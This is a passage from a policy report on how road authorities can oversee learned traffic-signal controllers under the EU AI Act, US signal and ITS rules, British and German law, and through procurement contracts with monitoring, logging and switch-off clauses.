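A city can also become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, although a contract may then allocate the duties differently. It can also become the provider by changing a product's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, if a city connected the suggestions of an advisory tool like Google's Green Light directly to the signals, with no engineer in between, it would probably be the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c).

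In that case the original vendor may not have to help, because Article 25(2) excuses a vendor that clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. A city with such plans should check the manual for this statement first. However, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that a disclaimer doesn't keep a product out of the high-risk class if the vendor's own marketing encourages high-risk uses.

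### What the regulator can demand

The market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, has much more access than a road authority. Article 74 gives it access to the vendor's documentation and the training, validation and test data, by remote connection where appropriate. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and testing and documents have proved insufficient. Article 21 also gives it access to the logs that the vendor controls. The regulator must keep trade secrets confidential, so the road authority may never learn the details of what an inspection found.

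Article 74 doesn't mention the trained parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine what the policy does. This is an odd omission for a learned controller, because the source code may show only how the network was trained and how it runs. The regulator could still test the policy's behaviour, or argue that the parameters are part of the documentation, but a vendor could contest either.

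If the regulator finds that a risky controller breaks the rules, Article 79 lets it order the responsible party to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If that party doesn't act, the regulator can restrict or ban the system. Article 82 also allows orders against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, so a vendor can't use its compliance documents as a complete defence. Fines are a weaker threat to road authorities, because Article 99 lets each member state decide how far fines apply to public bodies.

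The responsible regulator varies by country and may take some work to identify. Article 75 leaves critical infrastructure to national authorities rather than the EU's AI Office, even when one company built both the controller and the general-purpose model behind it. Italy's 2025 law on AI gave market surveillance to its National Cybersecurity Agency. In Germany, the government's implementing bill made the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, energy and railways, the default. Neither agency specialises in road safety, so both would probably need outside help to judge a signal policy. Ireland has divided enforcement among several sector regulators. Delays in setting up national authorities were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, so a road authority should ask its country's single point of contact for the Act which body covers road traffic.

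### Duties and evidence

| Duty | Responsible party | Evidence produced | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage risks (Article 9) | Provider | Risk analysis, test results against preset thresholds | Regulator, on request |
| Control data quality (Article 10) | Provider | Data sets and a record of their origin and gaps | Regulator |
| Document the system (Articles 11 and 18) | Provider | Technical documentation, kept for ten years | Regulator; a city that becomes the provider gets enough to assess compliance |
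| Build in logging (Articles 12 and 19) | Provider | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Whoever controls the logs; regulator, on request |
| Explain the system (Article 13) | Provider | Instructions for use | Road authority and regulator |
| Make supervision possible (Article 14) | Provider | Displays, override and stop functions | Control-centre staff and regulator |
| Ensure accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Provider | Declared metrics and the tests behind them | Road authority sees the declared levels; regulator sees both |
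| Manage quality (Article 17) | Provider | Written procedures and responsibilities | Regulator |
| Assess conformity (Articles 43, 47 and 48) | Provider, with no outside body | Declaration of conformity and CE marking | Regulator gets the declaration on request; buyers see the marking |
| Monitor after sale (Article 72) | Provider | Monitoring plan and performance analyses | Regulator |
| Use as instructed and supervise (Article 26(1) and (2)) | Deployer | Staff assignments and training records, in no set form | Regulator, on request |
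| Check input data (Article 26(4)) | Deployer, for data it controls | Detector checks, in no set form | Regulator, on request |
| Monitor and suspend (Article 26(5)) | Deployer | Notices of risk, record of the suspension | Provider or distributor, and regulator |
| Keep logs (Article 26(6)) | Deployer, for logs it controls | At least six months of logs | Road authority; regulator, on request |
| Register nationally (Article 49(5)) | Not specified | Entry in a national register | Depends on the member state |
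| Inspect and correct (Articles 74, 79 and 82) | Market surveillance authority | Evaluations and orders | The party concerned; other member states in some cases |

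## Finding the duties in transport law and in United States law

The EU's AI Act adds to transport law, which already makes a public body responsible for its signals whatever software runs them. In the United States, transport law supplies nearly all the duties that apply to a learned controller. Engineers wrote much of it for signals that follow timetables, so an authority has to work out what the law requires of a controller that has no timetable.

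### The American signal manual

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), the national standard for American signs, signals and road markings. It covers almost every road open to the public, including many private ones. The current text is the eleventh edition, from 2023, with a revision from December 2025. FHWA's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), the rule that adopted the revision on 5 March, describes the changes as technical corrections with no substantive effect. According to FHWA's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways*, states had two years from 18 January 2024 to adopt the eleventh edition as their legal standard. California's version is dated 18 January 2026, the day that period ended.

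A provision's label determines how strictly it binds an authority. FHWA's *General* (2023), the first part of the manual, defines a Standard as mandatory practice, usually stated with "shall". Guidance is recommended practice, stated with "should", and an authority may depart from it if engineering judgment or an engineering study shows the departure is appropriate.

A Standard in the manual makes the public agency with jurisdiction over a road responsible for designing, operating and maintaining its signals. The agency can pay a vendor to run the controller, but it stays responsible. Under another Standard, only an engineer, or someone working under one, may make the decisions that the manual calls for. Accepting a trained policy is therefore an engineering decision, even if the IT department handles the purchase.

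One agency may be responsible for operating a signal while another maintains it. Caltrans, California's transport department, is responsible for operating every signal on a state highway, including those that others maintain, under the signals part of the state's manual (Caltrans, *Highway Traffic Signals*, 2026). A city that maintains such a signal would presumably need Caltrans' agreement before installing a learned controller there.

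The provisions closest to monitoring are in section 4A.10, and they are all Guidance. Before installing a signal, the agency should settle who is responsible for its hardware, software and timing plans. It should then keep the controller working to its "predetermined timing schedule" and check it often enough to confirm this. It should also have a policy of recording all timing changes and letting only authorised people make them. This wording was already in FHWA's 2003 edition, many years before learned control.

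### A controller without a timetable

A fixed-time signal fits section 4A.10 because it has a set schedule, which a learned controller lacks. A strict reading of the guidance would rule out learned controllers, along with the actuated and adaptive signals that American cities were already running in 2003. It is more sensible to read the schedule as whatever the engineers fixed in advance: the minimum and maximum greens, the clearance times, any maximum wait, and the approved version of the policy. An inspector can check the log against all of these, although a controller can pass these checks and still serve a side street badly.

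A junction with four phases and a 90-second cycle starts about 3,840 greens a day, and a learned controller may choose a different length for each. A computer can easily store all these timing changes, but nobody will read them. An engineer needs to be able to quickly find much rarer changes, such as a retrained policy, a new reward, a different minimum green or a detector switched off. An authority should keep a short register of these, with dates and names, alongside the automatic log. With only the log, a change that altered behaviour at fifty junctions overnight could be almost impossible to find a year later.

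The words "authorized persons" fit a learned controller worst. An agency can authorise an engineer to change a split (a phase's share of the cycle), but a policy that changes the split every cycle is not a person. The guidance still makes sense if it applies to the people who can alter the policy or its limits. Those people may work for the vendor and install updates remotely, so the agency's list of authorised persons has to include them. The guidance is much harder to reconcile with a controller that retrains itself and puts the new timings into service without anyone's authorisation.

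Other parts of section 4A.10 need little adaptation. The agency should clean and service equipment as often as experience shows is necessary, and California's text names cameras as an example. A dirty lens matters more when a learned controller gets all its information about the junction from cameras. The agency should also provide for another way to run the junction during a failure, such as flashing lights, manual control or an officer directing traffic, and should have skilled staff available without undue delay. With a learned controller, at least one of them should know how to restore the previous software version.

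The manual also calls for engineers to review signals that are working normally. Its chapter 4D, which the AI signal maker Roundabout Tech has put online as *Design Features of Traffic Control Signals*, includes guidance that engineers should re-evaluate phasing and timing regularly because traffic changes. A learned controller that adjusts the signals every few seconds doesn't replace this review, because it adjusts only under the reward it already has. It can't assess whether that reward still suits the street, for example after a school opens nearby. The companion chapter on signals in general, Roundabout Tech's *Traffic Control Signals*, calls for engineering judgment on whether the timing program meets the needs of "all forms of traffic".

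Chapter 4D also contains a Standard that could matter more than any of this guidance. In Roundabout Tech's copy, it requires whoever designs or runs a signal to consider the access and safety needs of every kind of road user. A controller with no pedestrian term in its state or reward, like the one Kwesiga and colleagues built, doesn't obviously meet this requirement. Its vendor could reply that fixed code outside the policy guarantees a walk signal and enough time to cross, which may well be consideration enough. The Standard doesn't require equal treatment or set a maximum wait. An authority should still be able to show where it considered pedestrians and cyclists, which it can't do with a chart of vehicle delay.

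Coordination is another likely problem for a small pilot. According to the same chapter, signals within half a mile of each other on a major route should be coordinated. A city that gives one junction in the middle of such a route a controller that optimises only that junction is departing from Guidance, and an engineer should be prepared to justify the departure.

The main constraint on speed limits set by a learned controller is in the manual's first part. Laws, ordinances or regulations must support every regulatory device, and the manual defines a speed limit as one established by law or regulation. A motorway authority therefore needs a legal basis for every speed the controller can display, and it should check that this basis covers even the speeds rarely shown.

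### When federal officials look at a signal

An authority that wants to try a traffic control device or application that doesn't comply with the manual needs FHWA's approval first. Part 1 of the manual requires the request to include a hypothesis, a detailed evaluation plan, and either control sites for comparison or a reason for having none. The authority must report twice a year, deliver a final report within three months of the experiment's end, and stop the experiment if safety concerns arise. FHWA can also withdraw its approval.

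This would be a good way to introduce a learned controller, but most will never go through it. The manual regulates traffic control devices, which it defines by the message they give to road users. A learned controller normally shows the same green, yellow and red in the same order as any other, and only the software that times them is new. A vendor would need an experiment to add a fourth colour telling drivers that AI was in charge, but probably not to replace the whole decision rule while keeping the ordinary lamps.

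The manual leaves some room for doubt. It states that the absence of a prohibition is not permission, and that agencies should contact FHWA about practices it doesn't explicitly address. An authority can also request an official interpretation from FHWA, describing the controller and asking whether approved limits plus an approved software version count as a "predetermined timing schedule". The request would take the authority little effort, and an answer would help every other city with the same problem.

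Even then, federal officials might not see inside the controller. The manual requires the message shown to road users to be in the public domain, but it allows manufacturers to protect a signal's internal controls and electronics and gives road authorities no right to inspect a vendor's model.

### Systems engineering for federally funded projects

A second set of duties, in part 940 of title 23 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to intelligent transportation systems (ITS) when the federal highway trust fund pays for any part of the project. ITS are electronics and communications used to manage traffic. Section 940.11, in LegalFix's *Project implementation*, requires a systems engineering analysis, a structured account of what the system must do, how it will do it, and who will run it.

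The analysis has seven compulsory elements, and most of them suit a learned controller better than the signal manual does:

| Element of the analysis | What it could contain for a learned controller |
|---|---|
| Place in the regional ITS architecture, the area's plan for how its traffic systems connect | Links to neighbouring signals, the control centre and emergency vehicles |
| Roles of the participating agencies | Who approves updates and who can switch the controller off |
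| Requirements | Maximum waits, minimum greens, behaviour when a camera fails |
| Alternative configurations and technologies | A comparison with well-tuned actuated control |
| Procurement options | Purchase, lease or a hosted service |
| Applicable standards and testing procedures | Tests of the policy as well as of the data link |
| Procedures and resources for operation and management | Staff, monitoring and a fallback plan |

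The right-hand column applies the rule to a learned controller, although the rule doesn't mention machine learning. An authority could complete all seven elements without testing the controller on any unusual day. The only standards and interoperability tests the rule requires, as FindLaw reproduces it, are those the Department of Transportation has formally adopted. An interoperability test shows whether two devices can exchange data, so a controller could pass it and still ignore a pedestrian crossing.

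The comparison of alternatives may be the most useful element. Vendors often compare their product with the existing signals, which may have run on old timings for years. If the analysis must also include a retimed actuated system, the authority can find out how much of the promised gain requires a learned controller.

*Project administration* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the authority to show compliance before it gets federal funds for construction or implementation, and federal-aid oversight procedures then apply. The period before funding is a good time for an outsider to ask questions, because the outsider loses nothing by refusing, while the vendor loses a sale. But the required analysis is tied to the project, and Part 940 doesn't clearly require a new one when the vendor retrains the policy two years later.

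States can make the check more concrete. *Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS) Systems Engineering (SE)*, from the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT), extends the process to state-funded projects that connect to other ITS equipment. For more complex work, including traffic management on main urban roads, the local project team completes a checklist and sends it to MnDOT for review and approval. A Minnesota city that installs learned signals with federal money can therefore expect at least one reviewer from outside the city government.

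That reader may not look closely. The depth of the analysis should match the size of the project, which is reasonable for a replacement detector but makes it easy to approve a one-junction pilot with little scrutiny, and a new kind of controller usually starts with such a pilot. FHWA has also issued a memorandum on using the rule's flexibilities, under the 2021 infrastructure law, to avoid unnecessary burdens on state and local governments. The federal requirement does not cover a pilot that the city or the vendor pays for. Authorities should check the current text of Part 940 before relying on these details.

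### Britain and Germany

English and Welsh law puts more weight on results. Section 16 of the Traffic Management Act 2004 requires a local traffic authority to manage its road network to keep traffic moving, on its own roads and on its neighbours', as far as is reasonably practicable given its other obligations and policies. "Traffic" includes pedestrians. A controller therefore does not clearly help the authority meet this duty if it speeds up cars by making people wait longer to cross, or if it moves a queue into the next borough.

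Section 17 requires the authority to appoint a traffic manager, set objectives for different roads, and look for causes of congestion. It must also monitor how well its decision-making processes work and assess its own performance. None of these duties assumes a timetable, so they apply easily to a learned controller. But the Act doesn't specify what to log or how often to check a junction, and an authority could meet the duty across its whole network while one crossing performed very badly. Section 39 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 partly fills this gap by requiring authorities to study crashes and take suitable measures to prevent them, but this happens only after people have been hurt.

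Nobody outside the authority has to approve the controller. The government can demand information from an authority, issue an intervention notice if the authority may be failing in its network duty, and eventually appoint a traffic director to take over some of its functions. These powers are meant for failing authorities, so a strange signal policy at a dozen junctions is unlikely to trigger them.

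German law divides responsibility for road signs and signals between two bodies. Under section 45 of the road traffic regulations (the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*), the traffic authority, which must first consult the police and the road-building authority, decides which signs and signals to install and where. The body responsible for the upkeep of the road must buy, maintain and operate them. At least on paper, a learned controller therefore needs a decision from a body other than its operator. In many cities, though, both are departments of the same administration, and the regulations don't specify whether a retrained policy needs a new decision.

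The technical detail comes from the *Richtlinien für Lichtsignalanlagen* (RiLSA), the signal guidelines of the German road research association FGSV. They set out how to calculate clearance times and minimum greens, and they cover both fixed programs and signals that respond to traffic. They are not a statute, but practitioners treat them as the accepted state of the art. An authority can turn their values into fixed limits around a learned policy, which an inspector can then check. The guidelines can't be used to judge whether the policy makes good choices within those limits. The AI Act also applies in Germany, and under it the vendor assesses its own product.

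### What American AI rules add

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed on 16 April 2025, appears to address this problem directly. It applies when AI controls a critical infrastructure facility "in whole or in part". *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts.

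The law almost certainly doesn't cover traffic signals. It uses the definition of "critical infrastructure facility" in section 82-1-601 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Definitions* (2025), which lists 22 kinds of facility, including power stations, water works, dams, prisons and steel mills, but not roads or signals. The closest entry covers ports, railway tracks, trucking terminals and any "other freight transportation facility", and it would be hard to classify a city junction as a freight facility just because lorries pass through it. The section also defines critical infrastructure more broadly, as systems vital to the country, which might include a major road network, but the AI provision uses the narrower term.

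The omission makes more sense given that the legislature wrote the list for a law against trespassing on industrial sites, and walking onto a public street isn't trespassing. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Generally Revising Critical Infrastructure Protection Laws* (2025) amended the list to add broadband and wired communications. This could cover the fibre-optic cable that links a city's signals, but a controller that sets the lights does not control the cable in any ordinary sense.

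Even for a listed facility, the duty is light. The deployer writes the policy after it starts using the system, and the section doesn't require it to show the policy to anyone. The duty also applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the law doesn't define. Four of the exclusions in the Act's definitions closely resemble the four exemptions in Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act.

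MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that an earlier version of the bill also required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Legislators removed this requirement and kept only the risk policy, but the bill's title, on the last page of the enrolled version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), still includes the words "requiring shutdown capabilities". The shutdown requirement would have been more useful to a road authority than the risk policy, because an operator facing a blocked junction needs to be able to disable the AI's control. California's legislature has also considered a bill, SB 833, on human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure.

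Most of the Montana act limits what government may do. Restrictions on the private use of computing must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the act's definition of government actions includes tests and permits. A state rule that forced every vendor to submit its model for testing might therefore face a challenge. A city that sets conditions for a product it is buying for its own streets is in a much stronger position, because it is choosing a supplier, not restricting how the vendor uses its own computers.

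Federal rules on "high-impact" AI cover traffic control systems, but they bind only federal agencies. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued them in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. AI is presumed to be high-impact when it controls safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, and the memorandum lists traffic control systems as an example. The agency must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and make sure that people can intervene. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system must also review it. These rules would apply if the National Park Service ran a signal with a learned controller in a national park. They don't apply to a city or state that runs its own signals, and a federal grant probably doesn't change that.

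The most relevant federal document for a city is therefore one it is not required to follow. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, including those of Australia, Britain and Germany, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as those in a signal cabinet. According to CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025), the guidance has four principles: understanding the risks that AI brings, considering whether AI suits the task at all, governing and testing it, and building in human oversight and safe failure.

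Two of the risks CISA names apply closely to signals. One is drift, where a model becomes less accurate as conditions change. The other is bypassing a safety process, which could happen at a junction if a vendor added a quick route for urgent commands that skipped the minimum-green check. An engineer following the signal manual's guidance on schedules and authorised persons would not necessarily look for either. An authority can give the relevant principles force by copying them into its own procedures and tender documents.

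### Who outside the authority has to look

| Where the controller runs | Outsider who must look | What that person sees |
|---|---|---|
| United States, with federal highway money | The body overseeing the funds, such as the state transport department | Evidence of the systems engineering analysis, before the money is released |
| United States, without federal money | Nobody, unless a state adds its own review | Nothing |
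| Montana | Nobody under the Right to Compute Act | Nothing |
| US federal agency's own road | Nobody outside the agency, but a reviewer who did not develop the system | The impact assessment |
| England and Wales | Nobody routinely | Performance information, if the government asks for it |
| Germany | The police and the road-building authority, which the traffic authority must consult | The proposed installation or change |

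None of these rules requires an outsider to examine the trained policy. The American state reviewer comes closest to being able to do so. Part 940 already requires the analysis to define requirements and identify testing procedures, so a state department could ask for a maximum pedestrian wait and a test showing that the policy stays within it, without a new law on AI.

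## Writing monitoring rights into the contract

Even if no law requires anyone to examine a trained policy, a road authority can arrange an examination when it buys the controller. Most authorities buy these systems from a vendor, which often holds the logs and the model and may be the only party that knows when the model changed. An authority that doesn't secure access before signing may have to pay for it later or go without.

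### Buying AI before writing a policy

Egge, Tate and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role and Use Within State DOTs*, catalogued more than 60 uses of AI in American transport departments (DOTs), reviewed state policies and interviewed practitioners for Louisiana and a consortium of southern states. They concluded that the real governance questions come up in tenders and contracts, because most agencies buy their AI. An agency has to settle what rights it has to the data, whether it can audit the model, and what happens when the vendor discontinues the product. The researchers judge, without a count of contracts, that many agencies still use purchasing rules designed for road construction or photocopiers.

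Egge and colleagues list nine states that, as of November 2025, required some form of central approval before an agency could buy AI. Louisiana's technology office must review any AI-enabled software before purchase. These reviews tend to concern privacy, security and bias, so a reviewer could approve a signal controller without asking how long pedestrians wait. A review can still help, because the authority can attach the vendor's written answers to the contract.

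The National Operations Center of Excellence (NOCoE), which supports American traffic-operations staff, held an online meeting about AI on 24 June 2025 with 43 practitioners from 28 agencies. Its report on the meeting is titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations*, where TSMO stands for transportation systems management and operations. In a poll, 10 agencies had a published AI policy, 7 were developing one and 12 had none. The answers total 29, so at least one agency probably answered twice. Agencies with staff at a meeting on AI are also likely to be better prepared than others. When asked who would lead an AI project that had to start immediately, 9 participants chose operations or engineering staff, 5 chose consultants, 4 chose IT staff and 3 found it unclear.

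NOCoE held a second exchange in Sacramento in May 2026, with 20 transport agencies and national partner organisations. By then, according to NOCoE's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report*, the discussion had moved from whether to use AI to how to pay for, contract for, govern and staff it. A policy alone wouldn't settle the contracting question, because it binds a vendor only if the contract includes it.

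San José, California's *Centralized Transit Signal Priority Agreement*, signed in August 2022, shows how much ordinary purchasing language can cover. Under the agreement, LYT gives buses priority at 122 junctions for at most $500,000 over five years. Its software predicts when a bus will arrive and requests an earlier or longer green from the existing controller. The software controls less than a learned controller that chooses every phase, but the city had to settle most of the same questions.

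### Stating whose time counts

The contract should state what the controller is for and which road users come first when their interests conflict. An inspector can then compare the logs with a standard the authority chose. Without that standard, the vendor chooses the reward that the controller is trained to maximize. If people at a school crossing then wait longer, the vendor can truthfully reply that the controller complied with the contract.

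San José's contract aims to improve traffic flow, speed up buses and reduce air pollution, and doesn't rank these goals. The software must serve buses "while limiting impact to surrounding traffic", but the scope of services sets no numerical limit on that impact. The city's one firm protection is a setting in its own controllers that limits the extension of a green light for a bus to 15 seconds. Replacing those controllers with a learned one would remove this protection unless someone rebuilt it.

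The City of Airdrie's *Adaptive Traffic Signal Pilot System Solution* (2026) is a tender notice from Alberta, Canada, for an AI-based controller covering a whole corridor. Its aims are to improve traffic operations and network performance, shorten delays, and test whether the system could expand across the city. The notice doesn't mention pedestrians, although the full tender documents may. A more useful objective would be to cut bus delay without adding more than five seconds to the average pedestrian wait at any crossing, because an authority can check whether it has been met and a vendor can decide whether to bid on it.

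### Owning the logs

Logs are the main evidence of what the controller did. An authority without a right to them may have only the vendor's dashboard, where a monthly average can hide one crossing that performs badly every morning. It might also have to pay for each export, or discover after a crash that the vendor has deleted that week's logs.

In a tender for software that analyses signal performance, the Mississippi Department of Information Technology Services gave the state ownership of "all data used by, resulting from, and collected using the services provided". San José's narrower definition covers data that the vendor generates or saves in the system "exclusively for the City", so a vendor that pools readings from several cities to train a model could argue that the pooled data falls outside it. San José's terms are otherwise strong. The city gets copies of its data at regular intervals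 in an agreed format, and LYT can't use the data for anything else without written consent.

According to Egge and colleagues, Georgia's state policy requires AI contracts to define who owns the data, and notes that data may be used to develop a model, produced during processing or included in the output. The data produced during processing matters a great deal at a junction because it can help locate a fault. If a camera system counted nobody at a crossing where five people stood, that count shows that the fault lay in detection, not in the signal policy.

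A clause on logs could read as follows, with a schedule listing the contents:

> The Authority owns all data that the system collects, uses or produces at the Authority's junctions, including intermediate results and every record listed in Schedule A. The Vendor shall copy these records to the Authority's own storage at least once a day, in an open and documented format, and shall mark each record with the software and model version in use. The Vendor shall not alter or delete its own copy for three years, except where data-protection law requires it. The Authority may give the records to any evaluator it appoints. The Vendor may use the records to train or improve other products only with the Authority's written consent.

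The daily copy matters more than the statement of ownership, because an authority that owns its data but doesn't hold it still depends on the vendor for access. Three years is long enough to compare several winters.

### Letting in an outside evaluator

An authority may own every log but have no one who can interpret them. The contract should therefore let the authority appoint an evaluator, independent of the vendor, to interpret the logs and give a second opinion on the vendor's tests. It should also list what the evaluator may see, run and publish. Without these terms, the vendor could object to a particular evaluator, or to any evaluator, just when the authority has begun to suspect a problem.

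Standard vendor terms can hinder independent monitoring. Miovision, which sells traffic-signal technology, grants customers a personal, non-transferable licence that lets "Authorized Users" run its software for internal traffic management. A university team that wanted to test the software and publish the results might not be covered.

San José has a partial solution. LYT must keep documents that demonstrate its performance for four years after the contract ends. The city attorney, auditor or manager can inspect them on written request, or send a "designated representative", who could presumably be an outside engineer. This right covers documents and doesn't clearly extend to running the software. Another clause forbids either party to disclose project information without the other's permission, unless the law requires it. Publishing an evaluator's report that drew on LYT's documents could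 therefore require LYT's approval. A better clause would give the vendor a fixed period to remove specific trade secrets, but not findings, from a draft.

San José's main agreement overrides the attached exhibits, including the vendor's licence, wherever they conflict. Without this order of precedence, an authority could negotiate good access rights and lose them to the standard terms in an exhibit.

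### Knowing when the model changes

The authority can keep a complete register of changes only if the vendor reports each one. If the vendor retrains the policy without reporting it and waiting times rise, the authority may spend weeks looking for a broken detector.

LYT must give San José five business days' notice of changes that could affect the service, except emergency fixes, and fifteen days' notice of major improvements, with a description of them. This would be good practice for ordinary software, but for a learned controller it leaves too much to the vendor, which would decide whether a retrained model was a "major improvement". The provision also doesn't let the city refuse a change, and it doesn't require the vendor to keep the old version.

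A vendor can also add AI to a product that didn't have any. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US government's spending watchdog, found that federal agencies awarded some contracts in pursuit of AI, while in other cases companies introduced AI capabilities that the agencies had not asked for. A road authority could acquire a learned controller in the same way, through an update to its existing signal software. The clause should therefore apply to conventional signal systems as well:

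> The Vendor shall not change the model, its inputs, its reward, its limits or the software that runs it without the Authority's written approval. Retraining and adding a learned component to a product that had none both count as changes. At least 15 working days before a proposed change, the Vendor shall give the Authority the new version number, a description of the change and its purpose, and the results of the tests in Schedule B for the old and new versions. The Vendor may install an urgent security fix without approval if the fix leaves the model and its limits unchanged, and shall report it within one working day. The Vendor shall keep every version used in the past three years and shall restore the previous version within four hours of a request.

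Approving each new version separately would be unworkable for a controller that retrains every night. The authority could instead approve the retraining procedure once, with fixed data sources, a fixed reward and a set of tests that each version must pass before it controls traffic. The vendor would still send a notice for every version, and any change outside the approved procedure would need separate consent.

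### Setting thresholds for performance

Performance thresholds turn the objective into numbers that the controller can fail to meet. Without them, a dispute about poor performance would turn into an argument about what counts as poor. Both parties should accept a baseline for the thresholds before installation, because nobody can measure the old signals fairly once the new ones are running.

San José's numerical thresholds concern the technology. A priority request must reach a controller within one second, and the system must be available more than 99 per cent of the time each month. That allows about seven hours of downtime in a 30-day month, which is tolerable for bus priority because buses would wait at ordinary signals. The same downtime spread over morning rush hours could do real harm if the software decided when every light turned green.

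The contract also requires reports on delays to pedestrians and to vehicles on cross streets, which is more than many traffic studies offer. But the scope of services sets no maximum for either, so pedestrian delay could double without LYT missing a target. Definitions also need care. A priority call counts as successful if the bus goes through the junction at 5 miles an hour or more, even if the bus first sat through two red lights. The city would learn about the delay only because it also asked for reports on stopped time and on buses that need several signal cycles to get through.

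Before final acceptance, LYT runs a verification test using 45 days of operating data, in front of city and transit staff. If the system fails the acceptance tests, the city can demand repairs or return it for a refund. The city loses this strong position once the system passes. A learned controller that does well in May could do badly in December, so the acceptance thresholds should apply for the whole contract.

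### Training staff, switching off and leaving

Training gives the authority staff who can read the logs and recognise odd behaviour. Without them, the authority has to rely on the vendor to explain its own controller's mistakes. In the NOCoE poll, 15 of 20 respondents said their organisation offered no AI training. One participant in the 2025 meeting warned that "AI told me to do it" might not be enough in court.

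San José's contract requires training in the system's limitations as well as its features. The first round takes place before the first bus route goes live, and the second takes place after staff have used the system for a while and will have better questions. The city may record the sessions, which helps when trained staff leave.

The contract should also settle who does routine upkeep. A Missouri project uses cameras and predictive software to detect dangerous conditions on a motorway. Egge and colleagues report that its staff spent a lot of time redrawing the detection zones by hand, which they had to do whenever a camera no longer covered the right area.

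The right to switch the controller off includes an operational right to stop it and a commercial right to end the contract. In San José, staff can turn bus priority on or off at each junction, and the city can end the whole contract without cause on 30 days' notice. An authority with only the commercial right might have to leave a dangerous controller running for a month, while one with only the operational right might have to keep paying for a controller it had stopped. The contract should also state that switching off is never a breach, and that staff can do it without the vendor's servers, since those may be what has failed. The authority can also use each switch-off as evidence by comparing the junction with and without the controller.

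San José can safely switch off its AI system because its old controllers still run the lights. If a learned controller replaces them, the contract has to make someone responsible for keeping the fallback plan up to date.

When the contract ends, LYT must export the city's data free of charge and help move data and software to the city's new system. LYT deletes its own copy once the city confirms that it has a satisfactory one. These terms prevent the vendor from withholding the data. With a learned controller, the authority also needs the old model versions, because an injured person may sue after the vendor has left. Investigators can tell from the logs which light was green, but they need to run the model to find out what the controller would have done if the camera had worked. Miovision's licence lasts only for the paid period, and under similar terms the authority might have no right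 to run even an archived copy. The handover clause should therefore include a right to run old versions for investigations.

### What vendors want to protect

Vendors have reasonable objections to some of this. A trained model may be a company's most valuable asset, and a competitor with a copy could skip years of work. A public authority may also have to release documents under freedom-of-information law, so a vendor can't rely on the authority's promise of secrecy alone. The two sides have several ways to compromise:

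| Compromise | What the authority learns | What stays secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator inspects the model and its documentation at the vendor's office, under a confidentiality agreement | How the vendor trained the model and what it knows about failures | The details, from competitors and the public | The authority has to trust the evaluator's summary |
| An evaluator gives the model test situations and records its choices | How the model behaves in those situations | The code and trained parameters | Untested situations |
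| The vendor supplies a digital fingerprint of each model file | Whether the model has changed | The whole model | It doesn't show what changed |
| An independent agent keeps a copy, called escrow | Nothing, until an agreed event such as a serious crash or the vendor's bankruptcy | The model, until then | The copy may be useless without the vendor's software and staff |

Behaviour tests are probably the best starting point for most authorities, because they address a practical question and reveal little about the vendor's model. An evaluator could present a junction with one pedestrian waiting, add cars on the main road one at a time, and record when the pedestrian stops getting a green. But tests can cover only a small fraction of possible situations. A junction with eight lanes, each holding between 0 and 20 vehicles, has about 38 billion possible combinations of queues, so a million tests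 would cover less than 0.003 per cent of them. The evaluator has to choose the dangerous combinations, which is easier with knowledge of what the vendor trained the model on. For a controller that commands signals directly, an authority should therefore ask for confidential inspection as well.

A fingerprint makes both kinds of check more reliable. It is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The authority can compare fingerprints to confirm that the model controlling traffic is the one the evaluator tested, without having a copy of the model.

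Security is a second objection, since every outsider with access gives attackers another way in. According to NOCoE's *Cybersecurity for TSMO Peer Exchange* (2026), many incidents in traffic operations start with weak vendor practices or third-party access. Some transport departments now review vendors' access logs or issue credentials that expire. Agencies also increasingly require multi-factor login, firmware verification and regular patching in their contracts. The same rules can apply to an evaluator, who usually needs only read access to the logs and a copy of the model that isn't connected to any signal.

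Cost may be the hardest objection to answer. San José's maximum price is about $4,100 per junction over five years. If an outside evaluation cost $50,000, it would add a tenth to the total price. Cities that use the same product could share the cost of reviewing the vendor's methods, and San José's agreement already lets other public bodies buy on the same terms. Each city would still need local tests. At the 2025 NOCoE meeting, Michigan's transport security officer warned that a model trained on Michigan data might not work as well in Nevada.

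An authority can find out what each of these rights costs by asking bidders to price them separately. It can then decide whether to drop an expensive right knowing what it would cost to keep, and it will learn before signing which vendors refuse to offer a particular right at any price.

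## Setting limits on the controller and deciding what people must approve

The logs are of little use to an authority that hasn't written down what the controller may do. The authority also has to decide which choices the software can make alone and which need a person's approval. The learned speed-limit system on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, is a good example because its developers have published its inputs, its formulas and six months of figures on how often fixed rules corrected it.

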